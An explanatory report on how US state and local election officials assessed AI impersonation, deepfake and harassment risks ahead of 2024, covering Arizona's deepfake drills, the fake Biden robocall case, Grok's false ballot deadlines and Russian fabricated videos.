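# How US state and local election officials viewed the risks of AI impersonation and harassment

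## Who runs US elections, and what officials warned AI would do

State and local governments run elections in the United States, including those for president and Congress. In most states, an elected secretary of state oversees them, a different office from the federal secretary of state, who handles foreign affairs. County, city and town officials, with titles such as clerk, recorder or election director, run the voting. Many of these officials have faced threats since the 2020 presidential election. From 2023, as AI tools for making text, speech and video became cheap and easy to use, some officials warned that the tools would make matters worse, because strangers could use them to impersonate officials to voters, fool their staff and add to the abuse. The best-known warnings came from two Democratic secretaries of state, Jocelyn Benson of Michigan and Adrian Fontes of Arizona. Other officials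 thought the danger was smaller, or had more urgent ones to deal with.

### The work, and the threats after 2020

States differ in how much election work they delegate to local offices. Michigan delegates nearly all of it, to more than 1,520 city and township clerks and 83 county clerks, according to *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State* (Benson, 2024), written for a House committee in September 2024. The state office typically maintains the systems and standards that local offices share. Arizona's certifies voting equipment, maintains the statewide voter database, writes the procedures manual and trains county staff, according to *Statement of Adrian Fontes* (Fontes, 2023), given to the Senate Rules Committee. Local offices find polling places, recruit poll workers and count ballots, often with very few people. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York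 University, put the number of local election officials at nearly 10,000. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) reports that nearly half of all election offices have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third have none.

After the 2020 election, Donald Trump and many of his supporters falsely claimed that fraud had decided it, and election officials became targets of some of the anger. Benson described several Michigan cases to the Senate Rules Committee in March 2024. Someone threatened Joe Rozell, the elections director of Oakland County, with being "hanged for treason". A man approached Detroit's clerk, Janice Winfrey, on a morning walk near her home and told her she would "pay dearly". Fontes told the same committee that his family keeps bags packed in case they have to leave home suddenly, and that 12 of Arizona's 15 counties had lost a top election official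 since 2020, partly because of threats. At the March hearing, recorded in full in the committee's *Administration of Upcoming Elections* (2024), Isaac Cramer, who runs elections in Charleston County, said that more than 70 percent of South Carolina's election directors had left over the same period. None of these accounts involves AI, and the officials blamed false claims about fraud.

### Three things officials feared

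The fears about AI fall into three groups, each with a different target.

One warning was that AI would mislead the public. The clearest case is a deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A deepfake of a secretary of state announcing the wrong polling place is an overt impersonation, because it shows a known person to a general audience. But a false message can also mislead people without impersonating anyone, and much of what Benson feared was of this kind.

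Officials also warned that people would use AI to pose as a colleague or superior and trick election staff into departing from procedure. Montellaro, writing for Politico in early 2024, described a fake call in which a secretary of state tells poll workers to stay home on Election Day. Reuters' *Pastors and secret codes* (2024) reported that Colorado officials considered what a clerk should do if a voice like that of their secretary of state, Jena Griswold, ordered a change in voting hours. Election offices had already faced phishing, which uses messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to obtain passwords or access. Shortly before the 2016 election, Russian military intelligence sent infected emails to 122 local election officials under the name of a voting-system vendor, and the FBI later confirmed breaches at two county offices. The Brennan Center expected AI to remove the spelling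 mistakes that used to give such emails away, and to add voice clones, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person and can be made from a short recording.

Finally, officials feared harassment. AI can write threatening messages in bulk and overwhelm an office with paperwork that looks legitimate. Since 2020, activists had been sending the same public-records request to many offices at once, so the offices could share an answer. A language model can produce hundreds of requests that differ in wording and subject, which each office then has to answer separately. Mark Earley, the elections supervisor of Leon County, Florida, was among the officials who told the Brennan Center they worried about AI and records requests.

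### Why an obscure official may be easier to fake

Montellaro argued that election officials are more valuable to fake than a president because most people don't know how they look or sound, so an odd voice or a stiff face raises no suspicion. Yet most Americans still broadly trust them, and they appear in public just often enough to provide the recordings needed to imitate them. Carly Koppes, the Republican clerk of Weld County, Colorado, posts many videos explaining how to vote. She told Colorado Public Radio's CPR News that it "would probably be pretty easy" to fake her.

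Local officials also have a much harder time rebutting a fake. When calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024, the press and state investigators responded quickly. A county clerk without a press officer would struggle to reach everyone who heard a fake, especially if the local paper had closed. Swenson, Merica and Burke (2024), in *‘Congress is pathetic’*, reported the same worry about candidates for minor offices, whom voters know little about and who have few staff to answer a falsehood.

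When people made this argument, it was a prediction, with no recorded cases of faked clerks to support it. It also explains only overt fakes. A poll worker who takes a call from the secretary of state obeys because the caller is important, so a well-known superior is the better disguise for covert impersonation. Some local officials are also well placed to rebut a fake. Brian Kruse, the election commissioner in Omaha, told senators in March 2024 that he worried about "the AI of impersonating myself" to announce false polling places or deadlines, but he had technical staff in the building and good relations with local television, radio and newspapers, both of which are rare in small offices.

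### Benson's case

Benson set out her fears most fully on November 8, 2023, at a forum on AI and elections convened by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. *Written Statement from Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson* (Benson, 2023) lists "hyperlocal disinformation" as the first danger. Someone could feed public lists of polling places to a language model and send each voter a false message about their own precinct, such as a text about long lines or a post saying that flooding has moved the polling place. Naming a real building makes the lie more believable, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of such messages. At the Aspen Cyber Summit the same month, Benson called this "hyper-localized" falsehood one of her top worries and said she also feared that false messages about a precinct would call for violence there, according to Smalley's *AI-generated disinformation a top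 concern for 2024 elections*.

Her other four dangers were propaganda in the languages of minority voters, AI-written threats that would "flood the zone" around local officials and volunteers, biased AI systems for removing people from the voter rolls, and more capable cyberattacks, including phishing. She asked the Senate to consider heavier sentences for people who use AI to commit existing crimes against voting rights, and to make clear to technology companies that Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover the output of their own AI models. She also wanted limits on AI in voter purges, money for state cybersecurity, and stronger protection for election workers against mass harassment and doxing, the publication of someone's private details so that others can target them.

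By March 2024 the case had changed shape. Benson (2024), in *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State*, this time for the Senate Rules Committee, kept the hyperlocal messages, the minority languages and the cyberattacks. The voter purges were gone. Threats against officials now had a part of their own, in which she blamed lies about elections and did not mention AI; the link had become indirect, through the remark that threats rise as misinformation rises. She asked Congress to make threatening an election official a federal crime and to pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. (StateScoop's *With AI afoot, state election officials ask federal lawmakers for more funding* names a different bill, on voluntary guidelines for election offices, but the hearing transcript has this one.)

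The bill would have addressed only part of what she warned about. It would have banned materially deceptive AI-made audio, images and video of federal candidates, and let those candidates have the material taken down and sue for damages. It would not have covered an AI fake of a county clerk sending voters to the wrong address.

Michigan's 2023 laws have a similar gap, at least as Benson described them to the senators. One set requires a disclaimer on political advertisements generated with AI and makes it a crime to knowingly distribute a materially deceptive deepfake with the intent of harming a candidate's reputation or chances. A fake that gives false voting hours and isn't meant to harm a candidate would seem to fall outside that offense. Benson had described the AI rules more broadly when the state House passed the bills, referring to penalties for using AI to deceive voters "about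 elections" (Michigan Secretary of State, *Secretary Benson statement on House passage of legislation to improve election security*, 2023). A separate law makes it a crime to threaten or intimidate an election official with the specific intent of interfering with that official's duties, whether or not the threat involves AI.

In September 2024, two months before the vote, Benson testified again, this time to the House committee that oversees federal elections. Her written testimony does not mention AI. It opens with threats to officials, which she called a direct result of false information about elections, and goes on to foreign interference and the need for steady federal money. Over the summer she was still talking about misinformation "turbocharged through AI", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *AI's Impact on Elections*, so the omission should not be read as a change of mind. It does suggest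 that she could make her case about the dangers to election staff without mentioning AI.

### Fontes's case

Fontes gave the Senate his scenario a week before Benson's forum, under a heading that called AI the "next big threat" to voter trust. In it, a foreign agent makes a deepfake of the secretary of state telling voters that their polling place has moved because of a power cut. Confused voters circle parking lots in unfamiliar parts of town and get angry. The real secretary then goes on television to correct the story, but viewers have no way to tell that the correction is real.

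In May 2024 he called AI "a new version of the same old threats", according to the Washington Examiner's *Arizona election officials trained to prepare for deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). In October, with voting under way, ABC News reported that he considered AI the number one threat facing election officials. But as quoted in *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway* (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024), his "number one concern" was the challenges that officials had yet to face, and generative AI was his leading example of that uncertainty.

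Read this way, the statements are consistent, because one describes the kind of threat and the other describes how much of it to expect and how well officials knew it. Officials had dealt with false notices about polling places for years and had a rough idea of what to look for, but they had no such experience with fakes in their own voices. Fontes drew this distinction himself in the summer of 2024, when he told Democracy Docket that generative AI was another tool and that misinformation was "the actual weaponry".

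Still, "same old threats" understates his own scenario. Before voice and video became easy to fake, a secretary of state could settle a rumor by appearing on the evening news. If viewers cannot trust the appearance, officials lose that remedy, which is not quite the same as facing faster and more numerous threats. He also sometimes used stronger language for other dangers than for AI. On *Meet the Press* in May 2024, he called AI an "amplifier" of misinformation and called threats against election officials "domestic terrorism", as quoted in The Michigan Star's *Secretaries of State from Arizona, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Georgia Claim AI ‘Disinformation’*.

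### Officials who put other dangers first

Michael Adams, Kentucky's Republican secretary of state, said at a conference in August 2024 that of the 99 things election officials worry about, AI was "not in the top 10 or 20". He thought swing states might have a harder time, but that the technology was too immature to cause trouble everywhere, according to Hardy, in *Kentucky among states evaluating pitfalls, promise of AI ahead of Nov. election*. At the same conference, New Hampshire's David Scanlan, also a Republican, described the fake Biden call as one of a long history of campaign "dirty tricks", though a more complex one.

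Officials who ranked AI low could still be concerned about it. In October Adams told Kentucky legislators that it was too early to say what AI would do to elections. He quoted with approval Scott Schwab, the Republican secretary of state of Kansas, who had co-written an article arguing that AI would intensify existing risks without adding fundamentally new ones. Fontes said something similar, and Minnesota's Steve Simon, a Democrat, had come even closer to Schwab's view when he called AI an "amplifier of existing threats" in *Testimony of The Honorable Steve Simon, Minnesota Secretary of State* (Simon, 2023). Adams then asked for a law against impersonating election officials, which Benson's favored bill did not include. He said in the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Adams Discusses Impact of AI on Elections* (2024) that a fake of him or of a county clerk could do more harm than a fake of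 a candidate.

Other officials put different worries first. At the secretaries' summer conference in 2023, Al Schmidt, the Republican who oversees elections in Pennsylvania, said the most dangerous thing was losing experienced staff, because newcomers make more mistakes and a suspicious public assumes every mistake is malicious. Mac Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, told Cassidy of the Associated Press that the federal government's dealings with social media companies mattered far more than the cybersecurity issues discussed at the conference. Alabama's Wes Allen, another Republican, did not mention AI in his opening statement to the Senate on election security in March 2024; he wanted freer access to federal death records and a shorter wait before removing people who had moved away from the voter rolls. Georgia's Brad Raffensperger, also a Republican, called voting by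 non-citizens a serious problem, and Fontes disputed this on the same broadcast, according to KJZZ's *Fontes talks AI election threats, blasts non-citizen voting concerns* (2024).

Cramer's three main concerns for Charleston County were protecting officials, securing polling places and getting enough federal money, and he discussed AI only when a senator asked. During the June 2022 primaries, a local group had gone from one polling place to the next, harassing his poll workers and in several places calling the police to have the workers arrested. Amy Cohen, who heads the national association of state election directors, did worry about faked audio, but she told Reuters that robocalls take up hours of every official's time "even without AI". An election office has to rely on voters to hear the call correctly, recognize it as false and report it, and the office rarely gets a recording.

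David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered in 2023 whether all the talk of AI's power was "fueling even more paranoia and confusion" about elections. His concern is plausible, since people who already believe elections are rigged can cite AI as another reason, but he posed it as a question and had no evidence that warnings had done such damage. Matt Crane, who directs the Colorado county clerks' association, told clerks' offices to be ready without going overboard about catastrophes.

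Among the secretaries of state, the strongest warnings came from Democrats and the lower rankings mostly from Republicans. Party may not be the only reason, since Benson and Fontes also ran elections in states that could decide the presidency and Adams did not. Local clerks fit the party pattern less well. Koppes had already talked to her sheriff and county attorney about what to do if someone impersonated her, and Susan Corliss, the Republican clerk in rural Kit Carson County, Colorado, left a state training session on AI intending to review her security plans. Two armed guards stood outside that session because of threats. Down the street, Tina Peters, a former county clerk, was on trial over a breach of her own voting equipment, inspired by unsupported claims of fraud. Koppes told CPR News that some voters in Weld County had wanted her to do the same.

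## Deepfake drills and other preparations for the 2024 vote

Arizona rehearsed for AI fakes earlier and in more detail than most states. On December 15 and 16, 2023, Fontes's office held a tabletop exercise, a drill in which participants talk and act through simulated emergencies, at a hotel in the Phoenix area. The Brennan Center and the Elections Group, a firm that advises election offices, helped design it. The Institute for the Future, a nonprofit research group in California, made the deepfakes.

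The organizers called the drill the first of its kind, but only the use of AI was new. Fontes's predecessor, Katie Hobbs, had held a very similar one after the 2020 election, according to Arizona Agenda's *A shitstorm of an election*. In both drills, teams had too little money, and those that bought phishing training escaped a phishing attack. Ken Matta, who designed Hobbs's drill and helped present the 2023 one, said that no set of purchases could make the simulated election go smoothly. He wanted players to get used to solving problems under pressure.

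### How the December drill worked

Attendance counts differ. Arizona offered places to all 15 counties, according to the Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop*. The fullest account is *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024), the planning guide that the three partners published the following May. It reports participants from 14 counties, most of them in 10 teams of eight to ten people, which puts 80 to 100 people on those teams. Scripps News put attendance at more than 150 election workers. The higher number may include the separate tables for state election staff, law enforcement and vendors, or some of the observers, but this is a guess. The FBI, the Justice Department, OpenAI and Microsoft all sent people, as did the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security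 Agency (CISA), the federal body that supported election offices on security until cuts in 2025.

Each county team received an invented county and $30,000 to spend on protective measures. The options included anti-phishing training, backup phone and internet lines, and multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. The organizers set the budget too low to cover everything. They also adjusted the game to each team's choices, so only teams that hadn't bought anti-phishing training faced the phishing scenario. This made the trade-off clear, but it was easier than real life, where trained staff still receive phishing emails and some still click on them.

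According to the slides in Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Statewide Election Security TTX 2023* (2023), teams spent the first afternoon playing through the six months before the election, with each month lasting 15 minutes. The next morning they played Election Day, with each hour lasting four and a half minutes, and could no longer spend money. A facilitator at each table delivered bad news through videos, recorded calls and paper, and recorded the team's response without supplying the answer. People playing reporters walked around the room asking questions.

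The exercise opened with a video of Fontes greeting the participants and wishing them luck, and the real Fontes told them only at the end that it was a deepfake, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024*. In between, teams received emails and texts, supposedly from the state's election security office, designed to get their login details. A fake post under Fontes's name warned that immigration officers would be near polling places. CyberScoop's *Training days* describes a cloned voice asking for the passwords to voter registration databases, and an image of Michael Moore, the security chief in Fontes's office, planting a bomb at the company that prints the state's ballots. The designers made all of this with free or cheap tools that anyone could use online. Officials later destroyed the deepfakes so that nobody could misuse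 them.

### The court-order call

In one scenario of covert impersonation, participants heard a voicemail from someone who sounded like a member of the secretary of state's staff. The caller told them to keep polling places open late because of a court order that did not exist.

The message is hard to dismiss because judges do sometimes extend voting hours, usually at short notice, and the news would naturally come from the state office. A worker who obeyed it would keep accepting voters after the legal closing time, perhaps while a nearby polling place had closed.

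Harris and colleagues recommend that, before the election, the election office set up a phone number that staff and polling place captains can call about any unusual or urgent request. A worker who gets a voicemail changing the closing time calls that number to ask whether the order exists. The worker doesn't have to judge whether the voice sounds real, because the call goes to the office and not to the impersonator. If there is no order, the polls close on time, the worker saves the recording, and the office alerts its attorney and the FBI and announces the correct hours.

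To verify an instruction, the worker also has to be the one who makes contact. The Verge's *Election officials are role-playing AI threats to keep them from undermining democracy* (2024) describes a version of the exercise that journalists played in May 2024, in which a caller with a familiar voice extended voting until 9 p.m. Hours later, an email said the call was fake and told polling places to close immediately, in the early afternoon, and send in their results at once. State law did not allow results that soon. A player who accepted the email as confirmation that the call was fake could have ended up following a second dubious instruction.

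Calling back works only if someone answers. In a separate scenario in the guide, AI-generated calls jam an office's phones, and an attacker could combine this tactic with impersonation. The guide recommends that offices keep internal lines separate from the numbers they give the public.

### How the participants reacted

Most participants did not learn what was fake until the end of the second day. By then, Harris and colleagues report, many were asking for credentials when someone contacted them and confirming messages in group chats they had created with the secretary of state's office and law enforcement. Constance Hargrove, the elections director of Pima County, said she and her colleagues "began to question everything". Back home, she told her staff that if an email didn't sound like her, they should walk to her office and ask. Dana Lewis, the recorder of Pinal County, began cropping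 the photos she posted to show only part of her face.

Noah Praetz, a co-founder of the Elections Group who co-wrote the guide, described exercises in which trainers slipped in fake instructions that seemed to come from state officials. In Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI*, he said people started asking whether the voice was real only after this had happened a couple of times. An office might get only one such call on a real Election Day.

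It is also hard to know how much of the change came from the fakes. Before the first exercise, speakers had described how scammers use voice cloning. Before the second, state staff had urged participants to report anything doubtful and to get to know their counterparts in other counties and law enforcement. Participants who then checked messages with the state may just have been following that advice. The drill had no control group that heard the talks without playing the game, and no follow-up to check whether the habits lasted. Harris and colleagues, who had ties to the organizations that built the drill, do not report how many fakes the teams caught or acted on.

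No one measured the opposite mistake either, which is doubting a genuine instruction. On November 5, 2024, a judge in Apache County, Arizona, ordered nine polling places to stay open until 9 p.m. after printer problems caused long lines on the Navajo Nation. Votebeat's *Judge orders Arizona county to keep locations open on Navajo Nation* (2024) reported the order at 7 p.m., just as voting was due to end. The order closely resembled the fake one in the drills, and the journalists' version had even used the same 9 p.m. closing time. Votebeat did not report that anyone doubted the real order, but a poll worker who did and could not reach the county quickly might have turned voters away.

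Fontes told The Verge that he wanted people to be "vigilant but not mistrustful". The group chats fit that aim because they let an official settle a doubt in a minute or two. Lewis summed up how she felt by the end as "Trust no one", an attitude that would make a polling place harder to run.

Officials elsewhere found the scenario less convincing. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research organization, held exercises in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio between April and July 2024. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) reports that participants quickly dismissed the idea of a fake call from the secretary of state. They said that major policy changes do not arrive in a personal phone call, and some would check with colleagues in other jurisdictions before believing one that did.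 They thought an impostor was more likely to pose as a lesser-known local official and call temporary poll workers.

In the Bipartisan Policy Center's sessions, participants described how they would respond to a call they already knew was fake. In Arizona, participants encountered unannounced fakes among dozens of other problems, under time pressure. People tend to be more careful in the first situation, so the confident answers from the Center's sessions do not prove that Arizona's scenario was implausible. The point about poll workers still holds, because they work a few days a year and may never have heard the voice of the person who is supposed to be calling.

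### The journalists' exercise and the planning guide

On May 9, 2024, Fontes's office ran a shorter version for reporters, hoping that they would understand election procedures before they had to report on a crisis. It opened with a labeled deepfake of Fontes speaking German and French, neither of which he speaks fluently. MacDonald-Evoy (2024), in *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery*, describes playing for "Citrus County", one of five invented counties, with the same $30,000. The team received hundreds of near-identical records requests and ignored them while it dealt with other things. It then received a voicemail from a senior state official, following up on an email and asking for a username and password. The team thought the voice sounded off and called the official to check, though the reporters had just seen a demonstration of what AI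 could fake.

Arizona had held three exercises by the summer, including the one for journalists, and planned three more for law enforcement, according to The Cipher Brief's *How 2024 Battleground States Are Preparing for AI Election Threats*. Dwyer and Herndon reported that in one scenario, a fake headline on Election Day announced shootings at polling places and said officials had moved the vote to November 6.

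The planning guide appeared the day before the journalists' exercise. It works through hypothetical attacks like the court-order call and recommends seven steps:

1. Learn what AI tools can do, by trying them out, and train staff to recognize the threats.
2. Take control of the office's online presence. Use a .gov web address, register accounts even on platforms the office does not plan to use, and search regularly for impostors.
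3. Prepare to correct false information quickly. An office should be able to update its website and all its accounts in under 30 minutes.
4. Adopt standard cyber and physical security, including multifactor authentication and a way to double-check suspicious calls and emails.
5. Get to know local reporters, community groups and law enforcement well before the election.
6. Write down whom to alert in an emergency, from the phone company to the FBI.
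7. Meet with a local attorney and go through the state laws that might apply to each kind of attack.

Most of this advice would have been sensible before AI could imitate people. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, who co-wrote the guide, said much of the Arizona training reminded people of best practices. Following the advice could still be hard for small offices. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found only 31 percent of election office websites used a .gov address. The guide also suggests an on-call schedule and a communications lead with a support team, which an office with one employee cannot provide. Norden told Governing that the partners had sent the guide to every election official in the country. It is unknown how many used it.

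### What other states did

Colorado's defense against fake calls was much like Arizona's. Griswold told Reuters that she had instructed local officials to hang up and call her office if anything seemed unusual. Amy Cohen, of the state election directors' association, mentioned secret code words as an additional check. Harris and colleagues recommend agreeing on the code word in person, changing it from time to time, and asking for it before sharing anything sensitive.

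Code words work well for a small group of colleagues who see each other often, but poorly for temporary poll workers, because an office would have to trust a great many people to keep the word secret. A callback number avoids this problem because it doesn't need to be secret.

Benson told Democracy Docket that her office in Michigan had also developed tabletop exercises for clerks, law enforcement and first responders. Barbara Byrum, the clerk of Ingham County, attended one that included a fake video of the state elections director. She recognized it as fake because she knew how he spoke and moved his hands. But she wondered what would happen if the fake were a text or an email purportedly from the department's chief lawyer, with no gestures to notice. Her answer was to check the address or call the supposed sender.

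In January 2024, Minnesota held a half-day training on election security for representatives of 50 counties, which covered deepfakes among other topics. North Carolina added misinformation to drills that also covered severe weather. Only a few counties took part, but the state passed the lessons on to the others. Karen Brinson Bell, who ran the state's elections, said she had learned the most from a workshop where she asked five chatbots about voting in North Carolina and several gave wrong answers, a risk separate from impersonation.

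Some states also prepared to reach the public, since none of these measures would help a voter who received a fake call at home. Simon planned to enlist local and religious leaders in Minnesota to help correct false information, reasoning that their communities already trusted them. An official at one of the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercises would respond to false messages in Spanish by going "straight to the priest" at the local Hispanic Catholic church. Shenna Bellows, Maine's secretary of state, considered putting up signs in towns and at fire stations. In August 2024 the Illinois State Board of Elections began its first advertising campaign about election disinformation, on about 37 television and 270 radio stations.

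Illinois's advertisements could warn a large audience about deepfakes in advance, without knowing what a particular fake would claim. In Minnesota, local leaders such as pastors could answer a specific lie, but only after someone had noticed it and told them. Neither state appears to have measured whether voters became harder to fool.

Many states may have done less. In early 2024, CNN asked election officials in all 50 states how they planned to deal with deepfakes. Fewer than half of the 33 states that answered named a specific training, policy or program, according to CyberScoop. Some may have acted later in the year.

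### Why officials relied on ordinary habits

Few of these measures involved detecting AI. New Mexico came closest, with a statewide campaign called "Seeing is no longer believing" that offered voters a quiz and handouts on how to recognize manipulated media (New Mexico Secretary of State, *New Mexico's Statewide AI Public Education Campaign*, 2024). The planning guide also suggests looking for mismatched lips and odd shadows, and trying an online detection tool. But it warns that no such tool is fully reliable and that officials should not assume they will always be able to recognize a fake.

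Advice to look for odd shadows also goes out of date. Lewis recorded a 30-second clip for her own deepfake in the December drill and thought the voice was perfect but the facial movements were exaggerated. By May she believed the technology no longer had that flaw. A poll worker trained to listen for a robotic voice may be more easily fooled by a good clone, because they have learned to treat a natural voice as proof that the speaker is real.

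Calling back works no matter how good the fake is. It is equally effective whether the caller is a voice clone, a human mimic or an honest colleague who has misread a court order, and it costs almost nothing. However, it does not show how a fake was made. A clerk who learns that an order is false knows enough to close the polls on time, but has no evidence that the caller used AI. Someone would have to save the recording and have it analyzed to find out, which is one reason the guide tells officials to document an attack before doing anything else.

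## What happened in 2024, and how officials explained it

The best-documented AI fake of the 2024 election impersonated a candidate, not an election official. On Sunday, January 21, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a recorded call that sounded like Joe Biden. The voice dismissed Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters as "a bunch of malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's, and urged listeners to "save your vote for the November election". This was misleading, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

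### The Biden call in New Hampshire

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign denied involvement and Kramer said it knew nothing about the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, later reconstructed what he did from emails, texts and an interview with him.

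According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning. The magician made the voice clone with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. On Sunday evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, using a list of likely Democratic voters that Kramer had supplied.

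Other estimates of the call's reach vary widely. In *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), Scanlan told senators that between 5,000 and 25,000 Democrats had received it. Kramer told investigators he had sent it to 5,000 people, though he had asked the calling company for about 25,000 calls. The FCC's number is the most reliable because it comes from company records, but it counts calls placed, including some that went to answering machines. Nobody knows how many people listened to the whole message.

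Kramer also made the calls appear to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. This helped the state find out quickly, because confused voters called her back and she reported the calls to the attorney general on Monday morning. The same day, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced that the voice appeared to be artificial. Scanlan, the attorney general and the governor gave voters the same warning, and local radio and television carried it.

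It is less clear whether the call kept anyone from voting. Shortly before the November election, Reuters reported no indication that it had swayed voters and quoted Scanlan calling it "a wake-up call to the country". Scanlan had been more cautious in April, when he told senators it was "hard to know" whether anyone had stayed home, though he noted that turnout set a record for a Democratic primary with a president seeking a second term. But the write-in campaign may have brought out more voters than the call put off, so total turnout doesn't show whether the call kept people home. Comparing the people Kramer called with similar Democrats he didn't call would be more informative.

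Scanlan also told the senators that a live impersonator could have done the same thing, but that he worried about how easy AI had made it. New Hampshire legislators were then considering a bill to restrict deepfakes of candidates before elections. Scanlan said election officials should have similar protection, and Michael Adams later raised the lack of such protection in Kentucky.

### What happened to Kramer

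New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025 he admitted organizing the calls but said he had meant to warn people about AI. The evidence about his motive is mixed. He told investigators that he chose the former party chair's number partly because she had media contacts, which fits a plan to attract attention. But when the first news stories appeared, he sent the magician a link with the message "shhhhhhh", and he took responsibility only after the magician went public a month later.

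Kramer's lawyers also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar, the state had voted early anyway, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot. The convention still seated the state's delegates. The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The verdict doesn't show which argument the jurors accepted, so it is weak evidence about whether the law covers AI fakes. Attorney General John Formella said afterward that his office would keep working on the challenges AI posed to elections.

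The FCC had already fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, but for using a false caller ID, so a human impersonator using the same false number could have faced the same fine. The agency set the fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, sued Kramer along with three voters who had received the call. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from making similar calls nationwide. The ruling is a weak precedent, although the League called it a "critical" one. Kramer never appeared in court, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation*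 (2025) also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. All three voters had realized the call was fake and had voted anyway. In December 2025 Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer was refusing to pay either the damages or the FCC fine.

### Grok's false deadlines

In the next incident, an AI system gave false information without impersonating anyone. False ballot deadlines from Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's platform X, began to circulate on July 21, 2024, within hours of Biden's withdrawal from the race. Grok had listed nine states, including Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, where it was supposedly too late to change the ballot, but there was still time in all nine to change the candidates for president and vice president. The deadlines applied to parties rather than voters, so the most likely harm was that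 people would think Biden's replacement could not appear on the ballot.

Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but people shared its answer widely. On August 5, five secretaries of state, including Jocelyn Benson of Michigan and Steve Simon of Minnesota, wrote to Musk that the falsehood had reached millions of people and that Grok had repeated it until July 31. In the letter, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), they asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by election administrators, as ChatGPT already did. On August 21, X agreed to send them to vote.gov, a federal site, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024).

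AI was the source of this falsehood, but the secretaries treated it as an error and did not report that it had kept anyone from voting. A callback number or code word would not have helped. The secretaries had to persuade the company to change its product, and the change came a month after the first false answer.

### Three fabricated videos

In the last two weeks of the campaign, three fake videos accused election offices in swing states of fraud or suggested that they had failed to prevent it. Federal agencies attributed all three to Russia. Researchers linked them to a Russian disinformation network known as Storm-1516, which often makes videos with invented witnesses.

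The first video appeared on October 24 and seemed to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening mail ballots and tearing up the ones marked for Donald Trump. The county's election board, two Democrats and a Republican, denounced it as fake within three hours. The envelopes were the wrong shade of green and glossy rather than matte, and state law did not allow workers to open mail ballots before Election Day. The county Republican Party also rejected the video, and the person who had made it popular on X deleted the post. The next day the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, attributed the video to Russian actors in a joint statement with the FBI and CISA (ODNI (2024)).

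Experts did not think the video's makers had used AI. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, found no signs of it and suspected that the scene was "simply staged" (Tuquero, 2024, *Video doesn’t show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*). Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo said he knew of no publicly available model that could produce such believable hand movements. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who tracks Storm-1516, said the network routinely hires actors from the immigrant community in St. Petersburg.

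A week later, a video of about 20 seconds showed a man who said he was from Haiti and had voted illegally in two Georgia counties. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Brad Raffensperger's office looked up one of the driver's licenses in the video and found that it was fake. Raffensperger called the video false that night and asked Musk and other platform owners to take it down (Georgia Secretary of State, *Statement from Secretary Raffensperger*, 2024). The federal agencies blamed Russia the next day but did not say whether the video's makers had used AI (ODNI).

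The Arizona video came closest to what Adrian Fontes had feared. On November 3, Mira Terada, who heads a Russian organization called the Foundation to Battle Injustice, posted an interview with a supposed former aide to Fontes. The man claimed that Arizona's leaders planned to remove Trump supporters from the voter rolls at random and tamper with overseas ballots. For *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Actual Insider Saying Arizona Plans To Rig*, Thompson (2024) had TrueMedia.org, a service that detects manipulated media, check the video. Three of its tools found substantial evidence that AI had generated the audio, and a human analyst confirmed that someone had manipulated the video. AI use is likely but not certain, since detection tools make mistakes.

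The video did not impersonate Fontes or anyone else known to the public. An invented informant has an advantage over a voice clone because nobody knows what he is supposed to sound like. VERIFY's *Whistleblower video alleging Arizona vote rigging is part of Russian disinformation campaign* (2024) quotes Fontes calling the video a "stupid, ham-handed attempt" to influence the election. X suspended Terada's account. On November 4 the federal agencies said Russia had made the video and warned that such material risked inciting violence, "including against election officials" (ODNI).

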